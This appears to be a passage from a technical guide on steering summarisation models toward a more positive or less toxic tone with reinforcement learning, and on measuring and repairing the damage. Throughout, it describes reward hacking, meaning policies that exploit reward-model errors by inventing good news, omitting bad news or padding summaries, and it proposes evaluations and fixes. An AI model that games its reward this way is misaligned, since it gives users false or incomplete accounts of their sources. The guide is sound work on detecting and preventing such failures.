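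A developer can test the reward model without further training by writing pairs of summaries that state the same facts with different intensity, such as "The tenant is terrified of the landlord's son" and "The tenant is concerned about the landlord's son". The sources should support the stronger word. People read each source and choose between the two summaries, and the reward model scores both. If the model scores the milder version higher more often than people choose it, the drift toward milder wording probably starts in the reward, and weakening the KL penalty could make the drift worse.

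## Measuring whether the steering worked

Steering has worked if the summaries' wording is more positive or less toxic than before and they still keep the important content of the source. The reward can't show this, because training raises it whether or not the summaries improve. An average score over all test sources can't show it either, because it can stay level while the summaries of sad or abusive sources get much worse.

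### An evaluation procedure

1. Before training, set aside test sources that neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning will use. Sort them by their own tone or toxicity. For the negative and abusive ones, have people list what a summary must mention.
2. Write down what would count as success, such as a rise in positivity with a fall of at most 3 points in faithfulness on negative sources.
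3. During training, save the policy at several KL divergences from the reference model, for example 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 nats. Have the reference model and every saved policy summarise all the test sources with the same sampling settings.
4. Apply the automatic measures in the table to every set of summaries. Plot each measure against KL, with a separate line for each group of sources.
5. Use the plots to pick two or three saved policies. Have people judge their summaries alongside the reference model's, without knowing which model wrote which.
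6. Repeat the human comparison for the chosen policy on fresh sources, because the best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is.

| Property | Automatic measure | Human measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | A classifier not used in training | Compare the tone of two summaries without seeing the source |
| Faithfulness | Entailment, question answering or a language-model judge | Mark each sentence as supported or unsupported |
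| Coverage | A language model checks the summary against the list from step 1 | Check the summary against the same list |
| Fluency | A language model rates the grammar | Rate how easily the summary reads |
| Length | Number of tokens, and the share of summaries that reach the limit | – |
| Copying | Share of the summary's four-word sequences that also occur in the source | – |

The six results should be kept separate, because a combined score lets a gain in one property offset a loss in another. For example, a summary made of a complaint's most positive sentences would score poorly only on coverage and copying.

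A developer who tests only the final policy can't tell whether the run never worked or worked and then went too far. If most of the gain in tone comes before 4 nats of KL divergence and most of the loss in faithfulness comes after 8, one of the saved policies is already a good summariser.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows why evaluations should also measure properties that training wasn't meant to change. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter chat model with GRPO and subtracted a length penalty from the reward. With the heaviest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change. But accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41, and the model expressed more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty left both factual accuracy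 and expressed confidence at their starting levels.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of existing responses can't distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the problem elsewhere, so the test must include responses written by the trained policy. They found that none of 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning reported enough evidence to certify success. Their own experiment had no source documents, so it doesn't show which side effects a tone reward would have.

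### Splitting the results by source tone

This invented test uses 1,000 sources. Positivity is a classifier's average probability, and faithfulness is the share of summaries with no unsupported statement.

| Sources | Number | Positivity before | Positivity after | Faithfulness before | Faithfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 700 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 94% | 97% |
| Mixed | 200 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 92% | 91% |
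| Negative | 100 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 90% | 55% |
| All | 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 93% | 92% |

Faithfulness fell by 35 points on negative sources, or about six standard errors, yet the bottom row looks like a success. Average faithfulness fell by only 1.6 points before rounding, about 1.3 standard errors, which a careful developer might put down to chance. The average hides much of the loss because there are seven times as many positive sources, and faithfulness on those rose slightly, perhaps because the policy no longer invents complaints.

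Summaries must be grouped by the tone of their sources, because steering changes the tone of the summaries themselves. If they were grouped by their own tone, a false, cheerful summary of a fire would move into the positive group and make the negative group look better. The same applies to toxicity, where the important group is summaries of sources that contain or report abuse.

### How many summaries to test

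Toxic summaries are often rare, which makes a reduction hard to demonstrate. Suppose 3% of the starting model's summaries are toxic and steering halves that to 1.5%. The number of summaries needed from each model is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a real fall of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.03 and p₂ = 0.015,

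n ≈ 7.85 × (0.0291 + 0.0148) / 0.000225 ≈ 1,530

With a test set of that size, the developer would expect about 46 toxic summaries from the starting model and 23 from the steered one. The detoxification exercise tested 11 dialogues.

The formula assumes that every summary is correctly labelled as toxic or harmless. If a classifier catches 80% of the toxic summaries and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, the measured rates are about 3.4% and 2.2%, and the required sample size roughly doubles to 3,000. The formula also assumes that the two models summarise different sources. Giving both models the same sources usually reduces the required sample size, at best to about a third, if the analysis compares the two summaries of each source.

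Oversampling difficult sources helps more. Suppose 10% of sources are abusive and all the toxic summaries come from them. The toxicity rates on those sources are then 30% and 15%, and the formula gives about 118 summaries per model. A random sample of 1,530 would include about 153 abusive sources, so people would read nearly 1,400 other summaries that don't help measure the reduction.

Oversampling abusive sources requires finding them first, and a classifier used for the search will miss the kinds of abuse it can't detect. The toxicity rate in the oversampled test set also isn't the rate users will see, so the developer has to weight each group by its real share. This can make the overall estimate noisy. If 10% of real sources are abusive and the test set has 250 abusive and 250 ordinary sources, one toxic summary of an abusive source adds 0.04 percentage points to the estimated overall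 rate, while one of an ordinary source adds 0.36. The ordinary sources still need testing, since steering could also damage summaries that were already fine.

### When the reward is also the measure

Gehrmann argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics are the same kind of tool, because both score generated text and the score should match human judgement. Developers use the reward to change a model and the metric to find its faults. Yet when he analysed citations from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of the papers cited in one field came from the other.

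Reward-model researchers can overlook existing tools. One team built a translation benchmark for reward models and concluded that the hard cases needed more sophisticated methods, but hadn't tried a translation metric. Gehrmann tried a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters. It scored 86% on the hard English-to-Chinese cases, compared with 80% for GPT-4o, but only 59% from Chinese to English, compared with 77% for GPT-4o.

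He recommends that the two fields share methods but, citing Goodhart's law, warns against replacing one instrument with the other.

In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) measured what happens in machine translation when the same metric is used to choose translations and to evaluate them. They generated 20 translations of each sentence and used a metric to choose one. When they used the learned metric COMET to choose English-to-Chinese translations, the average COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but two measures of word overlap fell by about 4 points each, and BLEURT, another learned metric, fell slightly. When they used a language-model judge to choose Chinese-to-English translations, the judge's score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

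A second metric isn't necessarily independent of the one used for steering. When COMET was used to choose translations, scores on several other learned metrics also rose. The translations may have been better, or the metrics may share a bias with COMET, since many of them have similar training data and designs. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores for individual translations, though less than choosing with COMET did. These experiments used metrics to select from existing outputs, not to train a policy, so they don't show how large the effect would be for a steered summariser.

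For tone, the second classifier should be trained on different data from the reward model. If the reward model was trained on product reviews, a classifier trained on human judgements of news or call summaries is a better check than another review classifier.

### How far to trust automatic faithfulness measures

Three common methods automate the faithfulness check. An *entailment* measure estimates whether the summary follows from the source. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) describes this as treating the source as a premise and the summary as a hypothesis. A *question-answering* measure generates questions from the summary and answers them from the source, as *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries* (2025) outlines. If the summary falsely claims that the tenant's lift is working again, the question might be "What condition is the lift in?", and the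 letter's answer would be "broken". A *language-model judge* is a general model prompted to find unsupported statements.

All three check only the content that is in the summary, so none of them detects omissions. Measuring coverage therefore takes a separate list of required content.

*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared many checkers with human labels. The table gives some of its results on summaries. The scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, so a checker can't score well by calling everything faithful.

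| Checker | Type | News (CNN/Daily Mail) | Interviews | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Prompted judge | 87.9 | 85.4 | 79.8 |
| o3 | Prompted judge | 67.8 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted judge | 74.1 | 75.9 | 86.3 |
| FaithLens | Trained checker | 84.9 | 85.1 | 87.2 |
| MiniCheck | Trained checker | 70.0 | 74.3 | 77.8 |
| AlignScore | Trained checker | 45.7 | 75.8 | 76.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the best checker on this news set but did worse than GPT-4.1 on meetings, so a good result on one kind of source doesn't guarantee one on another. On a second news set, with one-sentence BBC summaries, no checker scored above 82. The team that built FaithLens also ran these tests, so an independent test would be more convincing. But checking 1,200 examples with FaithLens cost about $0.10, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2, which matters when the developer wants to score every saved policy.

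*Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash as judges of whether news summaries were faithful, using two older datasets. The models matched the human labels 86% to 89% of the time. But only 18.4% of the summaries in the larger set were unfaithful, so a judge that called every summary faithful would have matched 81.6% of the labels there.

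Two of the researchers then reviewed cases where the models and the label disagreed. After their corrections, the models' accuracy was 90% to 96%, although the figures for the larger set are partly extrapolated from 100 of its 242 disputed cases. The reviewers could see the models' explanations, which may have influenced them. They agreed with each other on 88% of the disputed cases in one set and 83% in the other, so some of these judgements are hard for people too.

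Agreement between two judges isn't good evidence that they are right. In Gehrmann's test of whether news summaries were attributable to their articles, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same verdict 89% of the time, while the human raters agreed with each other 73% of the time. But the prompted models' accuracy against the human labels was only 70% to 74%. He takes this as a sign that the two models rely on similar features of the text. *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025) notes that language-model evaluators can be competitive with people and still miss a large portion of errors.

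The human labels are also flawed, in a way that Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) call *Averaging Bias*. By the usual definition, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but people who give one verdict per summary often seem to accept it if most of its sentences are right. They had five open-weight language models judge each sentence in four collections of labelled summaries. For all five models, the human verdicts in two collections correlated better with a summary's average sentence score than with its lowest. In the other two collections, this was true for three of the five models.

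The researchers then examined summaries that people had called faithful even though all five models had flagged at least one sentence in each as unsupported. Of the 78 flagged sentences they reviewed, 61 were unsupported. This bias is a particular problem for steered summaries, which may contain one invented positive claim among several accurate sentences. Human raters should therefore mark each sentence, as in the procedure above.

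When the five models judged sentences automatically, the most accurate one disagreed with the human reviewer on 10% to 14% of them, depending on the collection. If a judge wrongly flags 10% of supported sentences and its errors are independent, it will reject 27% of fully accurate three-sentence summaries. The average share of supported sentences is less sensitive to such errors and is a useful second measure.

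### Checking the faithfulness measure on steered text

A faithfulness score may also change when a summary's wording changes but its facts do not. In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) rewrote summaries in seven ways that should preserve factual accuracy and scored them with six measures. Scores from all six changed to some degree. MiniCheck was among the steadiest, but it was less reliable on equivalent negations, such as "is not working" for "is broken", especially in legal texts. AlignScore's scores dropped sharply when legal summaries were paraphrased or compressed. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2024) found that only a measure based on ChatGPT consistently distinguished factual corrections from harmless edits.

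Steering is meant to change wording, so a factual-consistency measure that is sensitive to wording could produce a false alarm or hide real damage. To test for this, the developer can have people rewrite 50 of the reference model's summaries in the new tone without changing any facts, then score both versions. A large difference means the measure is responding to tone. Another quick test is to score summaries against the wrong sources, which should make nearly every score drop sharply.

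People should also check a sample of the measure's results for each model and each group of sources. Suppose a judge catches 80% of the starting model's unfaithful summaries but only 60% of the steered model's, whose errors are subtler. It could rate 8% of each model's summaries as unfaithful when the true rates are 10% and 13.3%.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
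| The reward rises but the second classifier's score doesn't | The policy is exploiting errors in the reward model | Have people compare this policy's summaries with an earlier one's |
| Both classifiers' scores rise but people notice no change in tone | The classifiers share a bias | Look for repeated phrases in the highest-scoring summaries |
| Average faithfulness is steady but falls on negative sources | The reward favours false good news | Have people mark those summaries sentence by sentence |
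| Faithfulness rises and coverage falls | The policy leaves out difficult content | Compare length and the list of required content before and after |
| Toxicity falls and reports of abuse disappear | The classifier penalises reported abuse | Score accurate reports of abuse with the reward classifier |
| Summaries get longer as positivity rises | The policy adds cheerful sentences | Delete the added sentences and score the summaries again |
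| Copying rises | Copied sentences earn a higher reward than paraphrases | Check coverage for the summaries that copy most |
| Summaries of different sources become alike | The KL penalty is too weak, or training has gone on too long | Test a policy saved at a lower KL |
| Faithfulness falls but people find no new errors | The measure is responding to tone | Score the rewrites that change only the tone |

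## Changing the reward or the training to prevent failure

A developer who finds that steering has damaged the summaries can limit the training, change the reward or collect new labels. Limiting the training takes the least work, so it makes sense to try it first.

### Stopping earlier or raising β

If one of the saved policies already has the right tone and few errors, the developer can use it. Otherwise, a new run with a higher β will keep the policy closer to the reference model. Neither option changes which summaries get the highest reward.

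In *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to continue the openings of film reviews, using a sentiment classifier's logit to reward positive sentiment. They tried several values of β, the weight on the KL penalty. With no penalty, the reward nearly reached its maximum, but the reviews scored close to 0 for naturalness when rated by a language model. At β = 0.1, they scored 0.94 for positivity and 0.73 for naturalness, the best results in the sweep. The distribution of rewards was closest to that of human reviews at β = 0.3. Nobody could have predicted these values before training, so finding the right β requires several runs.

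Raising β also gives up some of the improvement. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed a β of 0.2 to stop over-optimisation with a single reward model, which left the policy significantly worse than it could have been. In the job-cuts example, raising β from 1 to 2 lowers the false summary's share from 15% to 4%, but it also lowers the gentler wording's share from 18% to 14%.

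### Adding a faithfulness reward

The best test of a faithfulness reward in summarisation is *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, by Roit, Ferret and colleagues. Their reward was a ready-made classifier's log-probability that the article entails the summary. They used it to train an 11-billion-parameter model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, once with a weak KL penalty and once with a stronger one. Three people rated each of 100 summaries from each model.

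| Measure | Supervised only | Weaker penalty | Stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported, according to the classifier | 64% | 95% | 83% |
| Supported, according to people | 27% | 57% | 39% |
| Contains the important points, according to people | 62% | 78% | 71% |
| ROUGE-1 | 45.3 | 41.8 | 44.8 |

People who had no part in the reward judged twice the share of summaries to be supported with the weaker penalty. Only 24% of the human-written summaries in this dataset were supported, a lower share than for any of the models, which explains why ROUGE-1 could fall while the summaries improved. The two runs also used different sampling temperatures, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty.

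The classifier was much more lenient than the human raters, who were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation. Raters found 39 of the 100 summaries from the weaker-penalty run unsupported. In 28 of them, the error was a local addition, such as a name, number or job title that wasn't in the article. The classifier had accepted most of these, and reinforcement learning can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect. Roit and colleagues suspect that the classifier sometimes relies on facts it learned in training instead of on the article.

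Some of the improvement came from leaving out information. The team examined 60 cases in which the classifier's label changed during training, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the new summary had dropped a detail. One summary reported two arrests "on suspicion of manslaughter" after a boy's death at a water park, and the later version left out the suspected crime. A much smaller model, with 220 million parameters, learned to write summaries half as long as the human-written ones.

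### Weighted sums and thresholds

Roit's team rewarded only entailment. The simplest way to reward positivity as well is to add the two rewards, perhaps with weights. Another is to maximise positivity among summaries whose entailment score is above a threshold.

The table applies both methods to three summaries of the bakery fire, using invented classifier probabilities. Under the threshold method, a summary's reward is its positivity if its entailment is at least 0.9. Otherwise, the reward is its entailment minus 1, which is always negative.

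| Summary | Share under the reference model | Positivity | Entailment | Sum | Threshold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fire destroyed the bakery, and its uninsured owners will not reopen." | 80% | 0.05 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.05 |
| "Nobody was hurt in the bakery fire, but its uninsured owners will not reopen." | 15% | 0.30 | 0.95 | 1.25 | 0.30 |
| "Nobody was hurt in the bakery fire, and its owners will reopen soon." | 5% | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.35 | −0.60 |

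The sum of the positivity and entailment scores is highest for the false summary, because its extra positivity outweighs its low entailment. With β at 0.1, the ideal policy would write the false summary 36% of the time. Under the threshold method, it would write that summary about once in 35,000 attempts, and the probability of the true summary that mentions the lack of injuries would rise from 15% to 70%.

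A heavier weight on entailment can also correct the ranking, but the right weight depends on the source. Here it must be between 1.2 and 8.3. Below that range the false summary ranks first, and above it the bluntest summary does, because of a 0.03 difference in entailment that is probably noise. If the classifier had given the false summary an entailment score of 0.80 instead of 0.40, the weight would have to exceed 4.3. The 0.9 threshold rejects the false summary at either score.

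Adding the logarithm of the entailment probability to the reward, as Roit's team did, partly fixes the problem. The false summary then scores 0.03 and the best true one 0.25. But if the false summary's entailment probability were 0.80, it would score 0.73 and again beat the true one. This is because the logarithm penalises statements with a probability near zero far more than those with a probability only somewhat below one.

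A threshold penalises an accurate summary that the classifier scores at 0.88 but not a false one at 0.91. It also fails to catch omissions. "Nobody was hurt in Sunday's fire at the Harbour Street bakery" is true and might have a positivity of 0.6, so it would beat all three summaries in the table. The developer therefore needs a separate coverage requirement, for instance that the summary must mention the permanent closure.

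Research on constrained reinforcement learning usually states the problem in terms of averages. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the general form, in which training maximises one main objective while keeping the others above set minimums. A common method uses a *Lagrange multiplier*, a weight that the training code adjusts during training. For example, if the minimum for average entailment is 0.9, the weight on entailment rises when the average is below that level and falls when it is above.

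This saves the developer from guessing the weight, but the overall average can again be good even when summaries of sad sources are false. Applying the threshold to each summary avoids this problem. If the threshold applies only to averages, the developer should set a separate one for each group of sources.

### Capping the attribute reward

A developer may see no benefit in making a summary more cheerful once its tone is acceptable, and can then cap the reward by replacing r with the smaller of r and a limit c. In the job-cuts example, the accurate summary scores 0, the euphemism 1 and the false summary 3. A cap of 1 lowers the false summary's score to 1, the same as the euphemism's.

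| β | Cap | Accurate | Euphemistic | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | None | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 55% | 41% | 5% |
| 0.25 | None | 0.1% | 0.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.25 | 1 | 14% | 77% | 9% |

With the cap, lowering β produces gentler wording, which it couldn't do before. The euphemism stays nine times as common as the false summary, as it was in the reference model, so the false summary's share cannot exceed 10%, though that is still ten times its original share. A cap also suits GRPO, because when every summary in a group has reached the cap, their rewards are equal and training on that group no longer pushes the model toward cheerfulness.

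A single cap works badly for sad sources. The best true summary of the bakery fire had a positivity of 0.30, or a logit of about −0.8. With a cap of 1, the policy could still gain 1.8 points by claiming that the bakery will reopen.

In the closest research, *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) train with several rewards and use constraints to keep each one within the range where it is still a useful guide to quality. They found that this range depends strongly on how the rewards correlate with each other. A cap chosen for positivity alone may therefore be wrong once a quality reward is added.

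*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes how to decide how far to optimise against a single reward model. The researchers train with PPO and no KL penalty, plot a gold model's score against the reward, and look for the point where further reward no longer raises the gold score. They then train a new policy to reach that reward while staying as close as possible to the reference model. For summarisers trained with a tone reward, people who have read the sources would have to score the summaries in place of the gold model.

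Setting a target for the average reward is a weaker safeguard than capping each summary's reward, because a few very high scores can make up for many zeros. In the job-cuts example without a cap, the policy closest to the reference model with an average reward of 0.63 is the ideal policy at β = 1, which writes the false summary 15% of the time.

### Using several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, a policy will find it harder to exploit them all at once. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data, with different random seeds, and compared three ways of combining their scores:

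mean: (R₁ + … + R₅)/5

worst case: the smallest of the five scores

uncertainty-weighted: mean − λ × variance of the five scores

The table shows how this would work for the hotel review from the start, with three tone classifiers, invented logits and λ = 0.5.

| Summary | Three scores | Mean | Worst case | Uncertainty-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean room and friendly staff, but no heating for two nights and no refund." | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
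| "Wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful wonderful" | 5.0, 1.0, 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| "Clean room and friendly staff, heating for two nights and a refund." | 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 2.99 |

One classifier scores the summary that repeats one word far too highly. Taking the mean of the classifiers' scores still ranks that summary above the accurate one, while the two cautious methods rank it below. All three methods rank the false summary first because it really is positive in tone, so the classifiers all score it highly. Adding more tone classifiers won't change that.

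Coste's team tested the idea on general instructions, using a 7-billion-parameter gold model in place of people and deliberately reversing a quarter of the training labels. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, and final quality was about 75% higher than with a single reward model. With correct labels, the improvement was about 30%. PPO still over-optimised somewhat without a KL penalty. With a cautious ensemble, a β of 0.01 prevented this and barely reduced quality. A single reward model needed a β 20 times as large.

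Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results in *Helping or Herding?*, which used human preferences, including Stiennon's summary comparisons. They pre-trained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 largest reward models were all about 71% accurate on held-out summary comparisons, but two reward models built from different pre-trained models chose different summaries as the best of 16 more than half the time.

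Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members differed in pre-training than when they differed only in fine-tuning. In best-of-N sampling on Reddit posts, a larger evaluation model preferred the chosen summary to the supervised model's 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pre-training, and 90% with one that had separate pre-training. The evaluation model was trained on the same comparisons as the reward models, but a prompted language model that wasn't trained on them also preferred the ensembles' summaries.

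PPO still exploited faults that all five reward models in the ensemble shared. With the quality reward, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence of text they shared with the post, allowing for gaps. With an entailment reward, news summaries became shorter and lost their numbers. Labellers had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, but every reward model learned these preferences and training amplified them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases and can all give confident but wrong scores to text unlike their training data.

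Coste's and Eisenstein's studies conflict less than they seem to. Coste's experiment, like Gao's, couldn't measure the harm from biases in the gold model, such as scoring long answers too highly. Eisenstein's team compared the summaries with the human preference data, where such a bias was visible.

Combining preference reward models also requires changing how they are trained. The pairwise loss determines only the differences between scores, so one model may score every summary of the hotel review 5 points higher than the others do. The worst-case method will then almost never use that model's score. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with an extra loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero. Classifiers trained on single-text labels don't have this problem, although their scores may still need a common scale.

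Training with five reward models takes more computation than training with one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, fine-tune several reward models and average their weights, which leaves a single network to run. In their summarisation experiments, a policy trained with the averaged model beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons. Weight averaging relies on the models sharing the same pre-training, so it can't use the more diverse ensembles that worked best for Eisenstein's team. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys other ways to save computation, such as sharing most of the network between reward models, and cites a comparison in which separate low-rank adapters were harder to exploit than separate output layers.

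*Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested weight averaging and two other reward-model designs meant to resist exploitation. One of these, from *InfoRM* (2024), trains the reward model to discard information irrelevant to human preferences. All three reward models scored biased responses higher, so PPO increased the bias under study with each of them. The increase was fastest with weight averaging.

### Letting demonstrations set the target

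Rita and colleagues replace the instruction to maximise a reward with a target. For each source, they score an example of good output, called a *demonstration*, and reward the policy for matching that score:

new reward = −(score of the policy's summary − score of the demonstration)²

This gives each source its own target, which suits sad sources better than a single cap. In the bakery fire example, suppose the demonstration is the true, mildly positive summary, with a logit of −0.8. A summary that matches its tone earns 0, the highest possible reward. The blunt summary has a logit of −2.9 and earns about −4.4, while the summary claiming that the bakery will reopen has a logit of +2.9 and earns about −14.

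In the film review experiment, this method produced more positive reviews than supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations, with similar naturalness and no search for β. The reviews weren't based on a source text, so the experiment couldn't test accuracy.

The team also trained a summariser on 22,000 Reddit posts, using summaries that labellers had confidently preferred as demonstrations. The main reward was a general preference score. The table compares the results of matching that score and of adding a reward for brevity.

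| Summaries | Average preference score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 4.14 | 40 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | 44 |
| Match the preference score | 4.17 | 138 |
| Maximise a tuned sum of preference and brevity | 4.68 | 50 |
| Match both preference and length | 4.23 | 39 |

When set to match only the preference score, the method did so almost perfectly, but the summaries were more than three times as long as the demonstrations because it controls only the scores it is set to match. Once the team added length, the method matched both scores without any tuning. A language-model judge rated the resulting summaries about as close to the demonstrations as those from the tuned weighted sum, so the method removed the need to search for a weight but did not improve the summaries.

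For tone, the developer would need demonstrations that are as positive as each source allows. People would have to write or choose these, and training could use only sources that have a demonstration. A matching score also doesn't measure factual accuracy, and neither does Lei's polarity reward.

### Labelling the policy's own summaries

When the policy starts writing text unlike the reward model's training data, the direct remedy is to have people compare the policy's current summaries, retrain the reward model with these comparisons added to its data, and then continue training the policy. Roit and colleagues note that Stiennon's team did this. Retraining this way could have corrected the reward for misspellings like "thoght wise".

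No experiment here isolates the benefit of relabelling for tone. For a tone reward, labellers would have to compare summaries while able to see the source text.

The developer should also label pairs early, before nearly all of the policy's summaries are false. The reward model learns to tell false summaries from true or euphemistic ones from pairs that contain one of each. In the job-cuts example at β = 0.5, 72% of the policy's summaries are false, and about 40% of random pairs are mixed in this way. When 99.6% are false, fewer than 1% of pairs are mixed. The developer should also pair some of the policy's summaries with the reference model's, in case the policy now makes the same mistake in every summary.

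Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble could show when new labels are needed. Eisenstein and colleagues found that their reward models' rankings of the policy's summaries increasingly diverged as PPO training on Reddit posts continued, especially with a weak KL penalty. People could first label the summaries with the widest disagreement, but they should also label some at random, since all the models in an ensemble can make the same error.

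### Repairs that replace one fault with another

Each new round of labels or adjustment to the reward gives the policy something new to exploit. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues call one version of this *reward bias substitution*, where correcting one bias in the reward leads the policy to exploit another.

In Lamparth and colleagues' length experiment, the chat model lost factual accuracy, and its expressed confidence became a less reliable sign that an answer was correct. Its average confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while a measure of how well that confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that this happened because a length penalty discourages cautious phrases such as "I'm not certain, but", which take up words, and because reward models already tend to score confident answers higher.

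The trained models showed no significant increase in flattery, although a separate analysis suggests that a length penalty might encourage it. Among 14,375 answers to people's accounts of their own bad behaviour, those that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

Many published repairs target a single bias. According to *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), ODIN gives the reward model two outputs, trains one to absorb the preference for length, and discards that output before use. Lamparth's team retested two other published corrections on five reward models. One correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length across a set of responses from 0.32 to 0.04. But among responses to the same prompt, four of the reward models now scored shorter answers higher, and in three of them this bias was stronger than their length bias before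 the correction. On a set of mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy with one reward model dropped by 3.6 points.

A summariser trained with a tone reward seems especially prone to leaving out bad news, because several sensible repairs can also reward the omission. Suppose a policy pads its summaries of a tenant's letter with "What a lovely place to live!", and the developer adds a length penalty. The policy can shorten the summary by dropping that sentence, but it can also drop the one about the broken lift, which saves words and improves the tone. An entailment reward won't prevent this omission and can also encourage it. The developer should therefore add a coverage requirement before adding the length penalty.

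Whether a repair works can also depend on the summariser. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same correction to the same reward can succeed with one reference model and do harm with another. They recommend testing a repaired reward on at least two reference models, with best-of-N sampling or a short training run, and measuring length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. For steered summaries, the tests should also measure coverage and faithfulness on negative sources. The tests cannot rule out new faults in properties they do not measure.

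## Choosing between reinforcement learning and simpler methods

Reinforcement learning requires a tested reward model, a long training run and repeated checks for damage. A developer may get the same tone from a prompt, a filter or a lighter kind of training, so it makes sense to try those first. The main difficulty remains with any method that selects text by a tone classifier's score, because the method can exploit the classifier's errors whether selection happens during training or afterwards.

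### Asking for the tone

A prompt such as "Lead with any good news in the letter, but keep every complaint" needs no labels and adds only a few words to each request. It can also include a requirement that a tone classifier can't measure, such as keeping every complaint. The model has no score to exploit, but it may still invent good news.

Instructions control sentiment unevenly. When Alessa's team told models to keep the sentiment of product reviews, one model improved and another got worse.

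### Choosing among several summaries

Best-of-N needs no training, but every finished summary requires generating and scoring N candidates. It also can't produce a tone that the starting model never writes. Its advantage is that it uses only the ranking of the summaries, not the gaps between their scores. In the job-cuts example, the reference model writes the accurate summary 90% of the time, the euphemism 9% and the false summary 1%, while a tone classifier ranks the false summary highest and the accurate one lowest. The table shows which one best-of-N returns.

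| Summaries sampled | Accurate | Euphemistic | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 30% | 4% |
| 16 | 19% | 67% | 15% |
| 100 | 0% | 37% | 63% |

At β = 1, the ideal policy from reinforcement learning wrote the false summary 15% of the time, as best-of-16 did, but it wrote the euphemism only 18% of the time. Best-of-16 therefore produces gentler wording far more often at the same rate of false summaries. With 100 samples, however, best-of-n picks the false summary most of the time.

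Filtering out false summaries helps more than changing N, the number of samples. If a checker discards every false summary before the tone classifier ranks the rest, best-of-16 returns the euphemistic summary 78% of the time and the accurate one 22%. A real checker will miss some false summaries, and the tone classifier will tend to rank those highest.

Best-of-N uses less computing time than reinforcement learning if the developer needs few enough summaries. Stiennon's larger training run took about 320 GPU-days. If one summary takes one GPU-second to write, best-of-16 adds 15 GPU-seconds per summary and would use as much computing time as that run after about 1.8 million summaries. Training with adapters would probably take less computing time and lower that break-even point.

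A developer can also select sentences instead of whole summaries. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) reports that this raised Llama-3-8B's score on the FaithLens checker from 68.5 to 95.1 for sets of related news articles. But overlap with the human-written summaries fell, so a developer who uses this method should check coverage separately.

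### Training on the chosen summaries

Instead of sampling 16 summaries for every user request, the developer can sample them once for a few thousand sources, keep the best and use them for supervised fine-tuning. At one second per summary, sampling 16 for each of 5,000 sources takes about 22 GPU-hours. The trained model then writes one summary per request. Its wording usually shifts no further than that of the best summaries in the training set, which limits both the improvement in tone and the damage to the summaries.

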